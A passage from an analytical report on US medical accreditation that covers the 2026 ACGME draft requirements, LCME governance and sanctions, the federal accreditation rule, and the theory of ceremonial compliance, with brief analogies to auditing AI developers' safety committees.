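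The ACGME still requires each programme to evaluate itself annually, through a committee that includes at least two faculty members and one resident, and to discuss the results with its residents and faculty. If the self-study mostly duplicated this work, dropping it may do very little harm. It would do more harm in programmes that treat the annual evaluation as a form to complete and used the self-study to think harder. It is difficult to know how many such programmes there were.

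### The draft requirements of 2026

The ACGME is rewriting both its institutional and its common requirements, and neither draft is in force. It has proposed that the institutional requirements take effect on 1 July 2027, a year later than Klingensmith and colleagues had expected, if its board approves them. It posted the draft common requirements for residencies on 8 September 2026, took comments until 23 October, and has proposed that they take effect on 1 July 2028. According to an ACGME presentation to emergency physicians (2026), an internal committee usually reviews the draft and the comments, the board approves the final text, and the ACGME posts it for a year before it takes effect. The version for fellowships is further behind, and the ACGME was still surveying people about it in the summer of 2026.

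The ACGME currently combines three years of first-attempt board results. Under the draft common requirements, it would assess each year separately, and a programme would have to meet the standard in two years out of three. The ACGME notes that a programme that did so would avoid a citation even if nobody passed in the third year.

The draft rule is more lenient than the current one in some cases and stricter in others. Suppose a programme with ten candidates a year falls into the bottom 5% of its specialty whenever fewer than 80% of them pass. If its pass rates over three years are 80%, 80% and 0%, its overall rate is 53%, so it fails the current rule but passes the draft one. If they are 70%, 70% and 100%, its overall rate is 80%, so it passes the current rule but fails the draft one. A programme with one very bad year therefore does better under the draft than one that is mediocre in most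 years. That seems reasonable for small programmes, where two weak candidates can sharply lower a year's pass rate.

The draft also sets a new minimum for eventual certification, under which at least 90% of eligible graduates who seek board certification would have to obtain it within seven years of finishing. This is a real outcome and much harder to fake than a policy document, but it takes a long time to measure. A doctor who finished a three-year residency seven years ago began it ten years ago, so the figure could understate the quality of a programme that has since improved, or overstate the quality of one that has declined.

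Programmes would have to make more use of residents' survey answers, considering the results of the ACGME's surveys in both their annual evaluations and their plans to prevent burnout. The accompanying guidance warns them not to rely on the surveys alone.

Elsewhere the draft replaces requirements about what residents can do with requirements about what the programme offers them. The current text requires residents to demonstrate a commitment to professionalism, while the draft requires the programme to teach and assess professionalism. The draft makes the same change in the other areas of competence. The ACGME could argue that a programme controls its teaching but can't guarantee the character of every resident. But a lecture and an assessment form are much easier to produce than a competent doctor, and a committee that reads documents will have trouble telling good instruction from bad.

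The draft makes a similar change to patient safety work. Residents must currently take part in real or simulated safety activities, such as investigating the causes of an incident. Under the draft, programmes would have to provide opportunities to do so, but the guidance states that not every resident has to participate. CLER pressed hospitals on resident participation for 13 years, but it no longer exists, so it cannot report whether participation falls.

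A programme must currently demonstrate that it matches supervision to each resident's training and ability and to the patient's condition. The draft would instead require it to "maintain and adhere to" a written supervision policy. Without the words "adhere to", a programme could comply just by writing the policy. Inspectors could check adherence by asking residents who was with them during a difficult procedure, but they will visit very few programmes in a typical year.

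The draft would also hand some decisions to the hospital's own oversight committee. For example, that committee would approve a programme director who isn't eligible for board certification, whereas the current rules require qualifications acceptable to the ACGME's review committee. The hospital committee's members may know the candidate better, but they may also badly need someone to fill the post.

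The ACGME would ask for little or no routine evidence of compliance with some requirements. Its draft guidance confirms that it doesn't require programmes to log residents' hours, although the 80-hour limit stays. Programmes would have to maintain an "environment of inquiry", with regular discussion of medical research, but would not have to report on it. A review committee would probably learn of a breach only if somebody complained or an inspector happened to visit.

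## Why schools and hospitals submit to accreditation, and who controls the accreditor

No federal law requires a medical school to apply for LCME review. A school that refused could still teach and award degrees, but its graduates would have great trouble becoming doctors.

### What depends on accreditation

The LCME has power mainly because residency programmes, most state licensing boards and the organisers of the national licensing examination rely on its judgement. A sensible applicant wouldn't enrol in an unaccredited school, so the school would probably run out of students before any regulator closed it.

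Federal money matters less here than one might expect. According to LCME's *Programmatic Accreditation vs. Institutional Accreditation*, federal student aid depends on the accreditation of the university as a whole, which a different accreditor grants and which a medical school must have before the LCME will accredit it. A university whose medical school lost LCME accreditation could therefore still receive federal loans for its other students. LCME accreditation does open some smaller federal programmes, notably the Title VII grants for training health workers, and LCME's *Recognition* adds that Congress relies on the committee in various health laws.

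The ACGME has more influence over funding, because it usually assesses hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays teaching hospitals billions of dollars a year towards the cost of residents, but only for those in approved programmes. For doctors, approval nearly always means ACGME accreditation. Medicare also caps the number of positions it supports at most hospitals. Congress added more positions in a 2021 law, and AAMC's *CMS Announces Distribution of Last Medicare-Supported Graduate Medical Education Residency Positions* reports that the government announced the final batch on 9 November.

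A hospital that loses one residency can often use its Medicare allowance for residents in another specialty, so it may lose less federal money than it first appears. But it has to find other doctors to cover the wards in place of residents who worked up to 80 hours a week. If it lost its accreditation as a sponsoring institution, all its residencies would be at risk.

| | LCME | ACGME |
|---|---|---|
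| Why trainees need it | To sit the licensing examination, enter residency and get a licence in most states | To complete the residency that licensing boards and specialty boards require |
| Main federal money at stake | Title VII and some other health grants | Medicare payments to the hospital |
| Federal footing | The Education Department recognises it, at present until 2028 | The Education Department does not recognise it, but Medicare's rules refer to it by name |

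The U.S. Department of Education now has reason to ask whether accreditation is voluntary, because the law on recognition requires most accreditors to have a "voluntary membership". Its draft of a new rule on accreditors, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), uses a dictionary definition of "voluntary", under which people join of their "own free will without valuable consideration or legal obligation". Few deans would call their dealings with the LCME voluntary by that definition.

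### Sanctions and how often accreditors use them

Both accreditors can take several steps before withdrawing accreditation. The LCME's range from follow-up reports to probation (Section 2). The ACGME can attach a warning to a programme's Continued Accreditation, then put the programme on probation, and finally withdraw accreditation. A residency on probation must tell its residents and applicants about its status, which is a real punishment because the best applicants have other offers.

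The LCME and the ACGME both use the early steps far more than the last one, withdrawing accreditation. The most recent clear example of the LCME withdrawing it from an established school is from 2011, when San Juan Bautista School of Medicine in Puerto Rico lost accreditation, which it later regained. The ACGME withdraws accreditation from a few of its more than 14,000 programmes against their will. More give it up voluntarily, and some of those surely leave before the ACGME can withdraw it, so a count of formal withdrawals understates the pressure.

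An accreditor may rarely withdraw accreditation because schools believe the threat and fix their problems first, or because the accreditor is unwilling to use the sanction. We can't tell which from the number of withdrawals alone, so rare use doesn't show that the sanction is weak.

### A withdrawal in Los Angeles

Martin Luther King Jr./Drew Medical Center was a public hospital that served a poor part of south Los Angeles. Los Angeles County owned it, and a small medical university, Charles R. Drew, sponsored its residencies. The Los Angeles Times won a Pulitzer Prize in 2005 for its reporting on the hospital's failures of care.

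In 2003, after earlier critical reviews, the ACGME decided to withdraw accreditation from the hospital's surgery residency. The programme ran until the middle of 2004, which gave the remaining residents time to find places elsewhere, and the hospital lost its surgical trainees. Its other residencies continued for a while, although at least one other also lost accreditation in that period.

In 2006 the hospital failed a federal inspection, which put its Medicare and Medicaid funding at risk. The university then closed its remaining residencies, and about 250 residents had to move. The county shut the hospital's inpatient wards in 2007, and no replacement opened in the area until 2015.

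The ACGME carried out its threat against a hospital whose patients had few alternatives, so the threat was credible. But the residents, who had done nothing wrong, had to move, and losing one residency didn't rescue the hospital. It's hard to say whether the loss made things worse, because the hospital was already in serious trouble before the ACGME acted.

### Is a sanction that hurts trainees credible?

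Withdrawing accreditation punishes a dean or hospital executive by harming people who can't fix the problem. Students may have borrowed heavily for a degree they can no longer use, and patients lose the residents who staff the wards at night. Everyone involved knows this, so a dean may reasonably expect a committee of fellow educators to accept almost any reason to grant more time.

Accreditors can make the threat more believable by reducing the harm it would do if carried out. They can delay the effective date, as the ACGME did in Los Angeles, or let current trainees finish while barring new ones. The ACGME can also impose smaller sanctions, which are easier to use and therefore more believable, because it judges each residency separately. It can close a surgery residency and leave the same hospital's paediatrics residency alone, whereas the LCME has to judge the whole MD programme at once.

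Probation may do most of the useful work for the same reason. It embarrasses the school's leaders in public and costs students comparatively little, because their school is still accredited. It would lose much of its effect if schools came to think that nothing ever followed it, so the accreditor still needs to withdraw accreditation now and then. (Section 8 covers the sanctions that exist against AI developers.)

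### Who governs and pays each accreditor

According to the LCME, its two sponsors, the AMA and the AAMC, each solicit nominations for its professional and student members, while the LCME itself finds candidates for both public seats and one professional seat. The committee then elects members from these slates. The sponsors therefore choose most of the candidates but don't appoint the members.

Most of the members help run medical schools. Of the 17 professional members for 2026–27, six are deans and eight are vice or associate deans. The public members are a lawyer and an emerita professor of sociology. None of the members is paid for the work.

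The LCME's staff work from one office at the AMA in Chicago and another at the AAMC in Washington. The two associations own the LCME trademark, and the address for enquiries in the LCME's log of changes is at aamc.org (LCME (2026)). The sponsors also handle much of the LCME's data. LCME's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* directs schools to return one yearly questionnaire to the AMA, and to return others, including the one on their finances, to the AAMC.

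The sponsors also pay most of the LCME's costs. Medical schools pay dues to the AAMC, so they indirectly help fund their own accreditor, but no school's payment depends on a particular review.

The ACGME is less tied to any single sponsor. It is a separate non-profit corporation and has not depended on an AMA subsidy since 1981. Several national organisations, including the AMA, the AAMC and the American Hospital Association, nominate members of its board. Most of its income comes from annual fees on the programmes it accredits, so it has less reason to please one association. It loses a fee whenever it closes a programme, but it accredits so many that no single fee can matter much.

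### The profession as its own judge

Critics of these arrangements argue that a profession which controls its own accreditor will use it to serve its members. Practicing doctors gain if training becomes longer, more expensive or harder to get into, because they will have fewer competitors. Deans gain from standards that suit existing schools and discourage new ones. This can happen without bad faith, because a committee of deans may sincerely believe that a good school needs whatever their own schools already have.

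The Education Department makes a version of this argument in its draft rule, warning that associations' influence over accreditors could lead to credential inflation, barriers to entering an occupation, limits on school places, and slower innovation. The best historical example in medicine is the closure of many American medical schools in the years after Flexner's report. Many of those schools were terrible, but the closures also left fewer doctors and shut out many students of colour.

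The usual reply is that only peers can judge the work. A lawyer can check whether a school has a supervision policy, but it takes someone who has supervised residents to notice that a third-year resident is alone on cases that should have a senior surgeon in the room. The LCME also has rules against conflicts of interest. It told critics that these rules and a structured review process keep its decisions consistent and fair, according to *LCME defends med school accreditation process* in Becker's Hospital Review.

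The reply is a strong defence of peer reviewers but a much weaker one of peer control. The LCME needs experienced doctors on its survey teams, but that doesn't mean the schools' association should house the staff, or that deans and their deputies should hold two-thirds of the votes. Peers could still do the inspecting while more public members voted on sanctions and the accreditor's budget. This would reduce the problem but not solve it, because the public members would depend heavily on what the peers told them.

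The Education Department has proposed making peer review optional. Negotiators had asked for this so that accreditors could use experts who aren't strictly peers, and the department agreed that people outside the peer group can have similar or greater expertise.

### Diversity, nutrition and the executive order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14279 on accreditation reform. ACE's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* (2026), from the main association of American colleges, summarises the order as calling for new accreditors, prohibiting policies that support diversity, and requiring a focus on "intellectual diversity". The order names the LCME and the ACGME, and directs federal officials to investigate any discrimination that these two accreditors promote.

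The LCME acted before the president signed the order. Its updates on the redesign of its standards show that staff were explaining the elimination of element 3.3, on diversity, to medical educators on 27 March, almost four weeks earlier. The LCME then also dropped its requirement that schools teach students about biases in themselves, in others and in the delivery of care. That requirement was in the standards for 2026–27, and The Center Square's *National medical school accreditor drops remaining DEI requirements* reports that it is not in those for 2027–28.

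The ACGME's change was larger. *Nation's largest medical residency accreditor closes DEI department, retires mandates*, from the conservative outlet Campus Reform, reports that the ACGME stopped enforcing its diversity requirements, revised its procedures and closed its diversity department. The Education Department doesn't recognise the ACGME, so it couldn't withdraw recognition. But the president can direct the officials who run Medicare, and the ACGME explained the move in a letter as a response to "evolving national priorities".

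Supporters of the change think the requirements should never have existed. NTD's *National Medical School Accreditor Scrapping DEI Requirements* (2026) reports that Do No Harm, a group that campaigns against diversity programmes in medicine, applauded the LCME's change and said it had pushed to break the LCME's monopoly. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Medical schools ditch DEI* also welcomed the change and observed that the accreditor seemed to have acted before anyone forced it to. A petition cited in a document from New York State's education department (NYSED, 2026) asked the LCME to keep "structural competency", teaching about how social conditions affect health, so that doctors could treat all patients.

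Under political pressure, two accreditors dropped diversity requirements that they had applied to every school and residency in the country. One can find this worrying whether one thinks the requirements were good or bad. The LCME itself links its change to political interference (Section 2), and neither accreditor has emphasized new research on training as a reason.

The government has also pressed for more requirements. On 27 August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the education secretary, Linda McMahon, wrote to demand more teaching on nutrition. According to an LCME presentation (2025), their letter made an "urgent demand for immediate policy reforms" and for binding assessment requirements. Eight days later the LCME replied that it agreed nutrition was important and that all its schools already gave it attention, and by November it was presenting an action plan.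 More teaching on nutrition may well be a good idea, but the secretaries set the priority and the accreditor arranged to carry it out.

Canadian medical schools left the LCME on 1 July 2025. AFMC (2025), the association of Canadian medical faculties, described its leaders as "relieved" in light of recent events in the United States, but those events didn't cause the split. According to CKOM, Canada had decided to leave in 2021, after its standards had drifted from the American ones.

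### The federal rule of October 2026

The Education Department's final rule on recognising accreditors, released on 29 October 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the rule will require accreditors to consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and bar them from enforcing diversity requirements that the administration regards as illegal. The department said it had made "no substantive changes" to its August draft, so the draft is a good guide to the detail.

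Some changes affect the review process described in Section 2. Federal rules have required recognised accreditors to make schools do a self-study, and the draft replaces this with a "comprehensive review process" that need not include one. The LCME could keep its self-study requirement or drop it, as the ACGME has.

The rule also helps new accreditors. Previously, an accreditor had to operate for two years before seeking recognition. Now it can apply once it has standards, procedures and at least one applicant, though under the draft it must accredit an applicant before recognition takes effect. The department has also awarded nearly $15 million to support emerging accreditors and colleges seeking accreditation or a change of accreditor. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the public universities of several states, including Texas and Georgia, plan to move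 to a new accreditor backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis.

Beltramini (2026), of the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, argues that accreditation "has functioned as a closed loop for decades" and badly needs reform. The FTC (2026), the federal competition regulator, endorsed the proposals for similar reasons. Competition could lower costs and give schools an alternative to an accreditor that makes pointless demands.

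It could also let weak schools look for an easy accreditor. When the department loosened the rules in 2019, it thought that institutions with poorer results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies", according to its own draft. Few institutions changed accreditor afterwards, so there is little evidence so far for either this fear or the hopes for competition.

Even if the Education Department recognised a rival to the LCME, state medical boards and the bodies that run the licensing examination wouldn't have to accept the schools it accredited. Students at those schools would be taking a large risk until that acceptance came. The LCME's near-monopoly over MD programmes rests on dozens of separate decisions to rely on it, and the federal rule changes only one of them.

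### What separation would mean for the LCME

The rule affects the LCME most directly through its sponsors. *How Will Trump’s New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026) explains that accreditors of particular programmes will no longer be able to depend on professional associations for funding, staff, technology or office space. The American Veterinary Medical Association and its accrediting council have already announced plans to separate completely, as has the Association of Theological Schools.

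The law requires many accreditors to be "separate and independent" of related associations, but exempts some whose programmes use accreditation to obtain federal money other than student aid. The LCME probably falls within that exemption, because its accreditation makes medical schools eligible for health grants. This would explain how it can hold recognition despite its close ties to the AMA and the AAMC.

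The exemption may not help for much longer, because the August draft puts its new restrictions in a different provision, on conflicts of interest, which applies to recognised accreditors generally. Several of the LCME's current arrangements look incompatible with that provision.

| What the August draft prohibits | What the LCME does now |
|---|---|
| Sharing staff, services or technology with an affiliated association, or having offices in the same building | Runs its secretariat from offices at the AMA and the AAMC |
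| Asking an affiliated association for feedback on standards | Consults on its redesign through groups of AAMC members, and presents it at the AAMC's annual meeting |
| Voting on standards that affect a member's own employer | Has standards voted on by a committee made up largely of medical school staff |

Read literally, the ban on voting would stop nearly all the LCME's professional members from voting on any standard that applied to every school. The department is unlikely to have intended this and may interpret the provision more narrowly. Which associations count is also open to dispute. The AMA is plainly a professional organisation, but the AAMC could present itself as an association of schools. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Department of Education Proposes Sweeping Changes to Accreditation Regulations* concluded from an earlier draft that most accreditors of programmes would have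 to separate fully.

Accreditors get an extra year, until July 2028, to move out of shared buildings. The LCME's current recognition also expires in 2028, so it will have to seek renewal under the new rule. That review could be tough. In September 2026 the department's staff recommended denying recognition to the American Bar Association's accreditor of law schools, partly because of unresolved questions about its separate bylaws. The department's advisory committee deadlocked and then declined to take a position, according to Law360's *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue*. In July, by contrast, the committee backed continued recognition for the accreditor of osteopathic medical schools, which train doctors for a DO degree instead of an MD, with 12 months to meet certain criteria, as AACOM's *NACIQI Appoints Jeffrey Stroup and Reviews AOA-COCA Recognition* (2026) reports.

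Separation would answer part of the capture argument, because the AMA would no longer employ or house people who help to judge medical schools. But an independent LCME would need a new source of money, most obviously fees from the schools. It would then depend on income from the organisations it might have to sanction, the same conflict of interest that makes people distrust financial auditors. Blake finds that policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors, but disagree about whether the new rule will fix it.

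### Whoever recognises the accreditor can change what it enforces

The draft rule also bars accreditors from restricting access to a profession unless they give the education secretary "clear and convincing evidence" that the restriction is necessary, that its benefits outweigh its costs and that no less restrictive measure would work. Restricting access includes raising the required level of training in a way that may benefit an affiliated association. Accreditors need no such evidence to lower a requirement.

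This asymmetry is reasonable if professions mostly use accreditation to keep people out. It suits safety standards poorly, because their benefits are often hard to prove before something goes wrong. A medical accreditor might have good reason to believe that adding six months of supervised practice would prevent deaths and still be unable to meet that standard of proof.

More broadly, recognition gives a government leverage over matters it doesn't regulate directly. The administration pressured two private bodies, and medical schools across the country no longer had to meet requirements for lessons on bias, though Congress had passed no law removing those lessons. *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (Turner, 2026) traces the new rule to a 2023 campaign speech in which Trump pledged to reclaim universities from "the radical left".

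Later governments can use the same power for other ends. Negus (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation*, supports the legal principles behind the changes but warns that they "risk setting dangerous precedents" if a Democratic administration responds in kind. *The good, the bad, and the vague*, by the free-speech group FIRE, similarly finds that the final rule strengthens protections for speech in some places and risks creating problems in others.

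A government that approved AI auditors would have this power too. It could tell them to stop examining a particular risk, or to examine a politically useful one, without amending any law on AI safety. Keeping the government out would leave the choice of auditors to the developers or their trade associations, and medicine's experience with sponsors gives little reason to prefer that. Splitting the power among several bodies looks safer, since one of them could refuse to go along. State licensing boards could still ask for something the LCME has dropped, but they have long left such questions to the accreditor.

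## What ceremonial compliance means, and how to recognise it

An accreditor can have plenty of power over an organisation and still get only ceremonial compliance, where the organisation keeps the right documents on file but its daily practice stays much the same.

The idea comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why schools, hospitals and companies have so many offices and policies that seem to have little to do with their work. The article is a theoretical essay with illustrations and suggestions for research, but no original data.

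### Meyer and Rowan's argument

An organisation's formal structure is a blueprint of its departments, job titles and policies, and of the goals that supposedly link them. Meyer and Rowan doubted the usual explanation that this structure coordinates the work, because researchers kept finding organisations where staff often broke the rules, nobody carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything.

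Meyer and Rowan looked for an explanation outside the organisation. People share beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like, such as that a large employer has a personnel department and a factory has a safety programme. They call these beliefs "myths". A myth may be true, but people take it for granted without checking whether, for example, the personnel department achieves anything. As such beliefs spread, organisations build them into their structure.

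Organisations adopt the approved structures because doing so makes them look responsible, and makes it easier to get money and to defend themselves when something goes wrong. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps a building's owner avoid a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic forecast that nobody in the company reads or believes. It reassures investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they were prudent. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect organisations that conform to survive better, regardless of how efficient they are.

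Approved structures are general, so they may not fit the particular work an organisation does. A government curriculum may not suit a particular class, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Rules from different sources also contradict each other. An organisation could refuse to conform, but it would lose support. It could follow every rule rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they would soon notice that things weren't working. It could also admit that its structure doesn't fit the work, or promise to reform it, but either would mean conceding that the present structure is no good.

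Most organisations in this position find it easier to keep both the structure and the work but separate them. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look too closely. Staff sort out problems among themselves, sometimes by breaking the rules. Goals become vague or are replaced by categories ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), and data on how well the work is going disappear from view.

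A thorough inspection would expose all this and imply that people weren't acting competently and in good faith, so organisations try to keep inspection rare and polite. Meyer and Rowan say that outsiders cooperate, and name accrediting agencies among those who accept an organisation's credentials and ambiguous goals "ceremonially at face value". An accreditor might do this without being lazy or corrupt, because a settled relationship with a recognised kind of organisation is more predictable than the results of an investigation.

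This last step fits American medical accreditation only in part, because the accreditors don't always seem to be acting out of politeness. The LCME collects complaints from students and put Saint Louis University on probation, and the ACGME closed a surgery residency in Los Angeles. The theory fits better where the LCME asks for bylaws without asking whether anyone follows them.

Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling to be worst where outsiders can't easily judge the product. They point out that a customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Doctors are probably somewhere in between, because board examinations test what they know, but hardly anyone could trace a patient's death to poor supervision during the surgeon's training ten years earlier.

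### Two different gaps

Meyer and Rowan were mostly concerned with the policy-practice gap, in which people don't follow the written rule in their daily work. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this focus obscures the means-ends gap, in which people follow the rule but it doesn't produce the intended result. In their view, pressure for accountability and transparency has pushed organisations to do what their policies say, and the means-ends gap is now the more common and more serious failure.

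Suppose a hospital requires residents to complete a checklist whenever they hand patients over to the next shift. If residents fill in a week's worth of checklists on Friday afternoon, the hospital has a policy-practice gap. It has a means-ends gap if residents complete each checklist carefully at the bedside but the next shift still misses as many urgent problems as before.

The two gaps need opposite remedies. Stricter enforcement may close the first, but it makes the second worse, because residents spend even more time on a checklist that doesn't help. Detecting the two gaps also takes different evidence. An inspector who talks to the night shift has a good chance of learning that people fill in the checklists on Fridays, but would learn little about whether the checklists prevent harm. Finding that out takes patient data and some kind of comparison.

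Bromley and Powell expect organisations with a means-ends gap to become more complex, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their core goals. The reason is that people put their effort into monitoring an activity when nobody can tell whether it achieves its purpose. A medical school that appoints new staff to keep up with changes to the LCME's questionnaire would show all three effects, although some recent changes have clearly improved the questions.

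Both gaps can exist in one company. Hasle and co-authors studied how four large Greenlandic companies implemented their work-environment policies, and found policy-practice gaps at the top and means-ends gaps at the local level. A reviewer who met only the executives could miss the local gaps. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Management Studies*, argues that researchers who study corporate social responsibility need to move on from whether companies carry out such activities to what the activities do for the environment and society.

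### Auditing the controls instead of the work

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explains how auditors can unintentionally encourage both gaps. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems for controlling itself and spend less time on the work those systems control. An auditor of surgical safety, for example, might never watch an operation, and instead check that the hospital has a system for reporting incidents, that a named person reviews the reports, and that the minutes record the review.

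This is sensible up to a point, because an auditor can watch only a few operations, while a good reporting system covers every day of the year. But she needs records to check, so the hospital has a reason to get good at producing them. A summary of Power's research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, calls this an imperative to "make things auditable". Its example is value-for-money audits, which were meant to judge whether public programmes were effective but tended to concentrate on costs and easily measured outputs.

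The LCME does the same when it asks who reviews a school's own data on student mistreatment but doesn't ask for the data. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by confirming that a developer's risk committee had signed off on a safety test but not checking how staff ran it.

### When judges accept the structure as proof

Lauren Edelman's research on American employment law shows that evaluators who rely on structures for long enough can come to treat them as evidence of compliance. The civil rights statutes of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but didn't require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers still created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer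 had not discriminated. They call this process legal endogeneity, in which the organisations subject to a law shape what counts as obeying it.

The evidence is a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students coded whether each judge had *deferred* to a structure, meaning that the judge treated it as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was any good. Judges deferred most when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intentions.

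Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analyse the same opinions and describe three ways in which judges deferred:

- Some never asked about quality. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he hadn't used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that it would be useless.
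- Others called a structure adequate while reciting facts that showed otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer had gone back and changed the rating system it used to choose whom to lay off, and the court dismissed this as irrelevant.
- A few admitted the flaws and deferred anyway. The harassment policy in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) told employees to complain to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

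Deference became more common. In the district courts, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges gave no real scrutiny to about half of all the structures they treated as relevant.

Krieger and colleagues also found that each structure a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning at least something, after adjusting for the type of case, the court and the employee's characteristics. When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the fall was about 70%. Employers therefore gained almost as much from a structure the judge didn't examine as from one that passed examination.

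A judge might decide for the employer first and then cite the policy to justify the decision, and written opinions can't rule this out. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to think that this doesn't fully explain the association. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. It was also just as strong in a subset of 450 opinions in which the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour, so a judge acting strategically would have chosen a different justification.

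Accreditors know far more about medical education than most judges know about personnel management, and the LCME's visitors can ask for more documents and talk to students, so they should be harder to impress. But like judges, they must infer what they can't see from what they can. AI auditing could start further along the path Edelman describes than employment law did, because developers already write the safety frameworks that the law requires them to follow.

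### What ceremonial compliance is not

People tend to call anything disappointing in an audited organisation "box-ticking", even though the term then covers problems that need different responses. Suppose a standard requires every hospital to have a committee that meets monthly to review safety incidents reported by residents. Five hospitals each have such a committee on paper.

| What happens at the hospital | What it is | What would reveal it |
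|---|---|---|
| The committee has never met, and an administrator invents the minutes. | Fraud | The calendars of the supposed members |
| The committee meets every month, hears the incidents read out and notes them. Nothing changes on the wards, and nobody expects it to. | Ceremonial compliance | Following several incidents from the report to the ward |
| The committee springs to life three months before each inspection, and residents get a briefing on what to tell the inspectors. | Coaching for the test | The dates of its meetings and decisions |
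| The committee calls for more doctors at night. The hospital advertises the jobs twice and can't fill them. | Honest failure | Budgets and job advertisements |
| The hospital carries out everything the committee recommends, but residents report only trivial incidents, so patients are no safer. | Sincere compliance with a useless rule | Data on harm to patients, from a source other than the reports |

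Fraud requires a false statement, and the second hospital has made none. Its minutes are accurate, which is why ceremonial compliance can pass a careful document check that would catch fraud. The fifth hospital has a means-ends gap, meaning that it follows the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose, so complaints should go to the people who wrote the rule.

These categories overlap in practice. A hospital that rehearses its residents for an inspection probably complies only ceremonially the rest of the time, and when residents misreport their hours (Section 6), a ceremonial rule can also produce false records.

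Intentions are especially hard to read from outside. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies to study how the companies responded to stakeholder pressure. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers faked compliance deliberately, typically where outsiders knew much less than the company did. Others muddled through, because outsiders wanted incompatible things and the managers disagreed about what to do. The definition of ceremonial compliance doesn't require bad faith. An accreditor should care which of these happened if it wants to punish someone, but it can leave the question open if it only wants to know whether practice matches policy.

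A harder case is a committee at an AI developer that reviews every model before release, keeps full minutes, and has not changed a decision in three years. The committee may be purely ceremonial, or engineers may have learned what it will refuse and fix those problems before bringing it a model. A committee that works very well might rarely need to refuse a release, for the same reason that an accreditor with a credible threat to withdraw accreditation might rarely have to do so.

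An auditor can learn more by comparing the first draft of a release plan with the version that reached the committee than by reading the minutes, which would look the same whether the committee influences decisions or is only ceremonial. If staff added safeguards between the two versions and say they did so with the committee in mind, the committee is doing its job. The auditor should also find out when members get their papers. If the papers arrive the evening before a launch that the company has already announced, the committee is almost certainly ceremonial.

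In other cases, the judgement depends on how much time has passed. Suppose a company appoints a head of safety who has no staff, no budget and no authority to stop anything. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers that did much the same with their equal-opportunity officers. It's too early to call the appointment ceremonial after a month, but not after two years if nothing has changed. A medical school that copies another school's mistreatment policy word for word may also look insincere, but the copying doesn't matter if students use the policy and the school acts on their complaints.

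### How a form can become real

A lot of real change may begin as ceremonial compliance. A hospital that creates a patient-safety post only to satisfy an accreditor has to appoint someone, who will probably care about patient safety and want the job to matter. Colleagues start to bring problems to the new officer. A nurse who used to have only an opinion about unsafe staffing can now point to a policy the hospital signed. On this view, the documents an accreditor demands help insiders press for change, and it would be foolish to dismiss the documents because nothing changed in the first year.

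Meyer and Rowan accept part of this. They think that people who publicly commit to a structure also commit to "making things work out backstage", and that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are worse for society overall. Power's *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) likewise concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may add to it.

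Some evidence suggests that ceremonial compliance can become real. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting method largely for show. The agency later hired people who believed in such methods, and as their numbers and influence grew, it began to budget that way in earnest. The hospitals CLER visited may fit the same pattern, since they began counting residents' incident reports well before more of their senior residents took part in investigations.

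Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly that examined which corporate diversity measures increased the number of women and minorities in management. Plans worked when they had tangible goals and someone would hold the company accountable for them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes were more common but did little. Companies presumably hired people to run those too, so creating a post and filling it with a sincere person is not enough to make a measure work.

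Outside evaluation seems to help somewhat. Brandtner (2021) compared what non-profit organisations reported about their management practices in a survey with about five million words from their websites. Evaluation and professional management stopped organisations from embellishing. But what organisations said still often differed from what they did, and outside ratings led some to understate their use of management practices.

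But if an organisation gets full credit for a structure as soon as it adopts it, the people inside who want to make it work lose their best argument for more money and authority. In *Leopold*, the court counted the complaint procedure in the employer's favour even though the employee testified that she and several co-workers were too afraid to use it. The possibility that a new structure will grow is a good reason to require it, but not to accept its existence as proof that it works.

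### How much a pass tells an outsider

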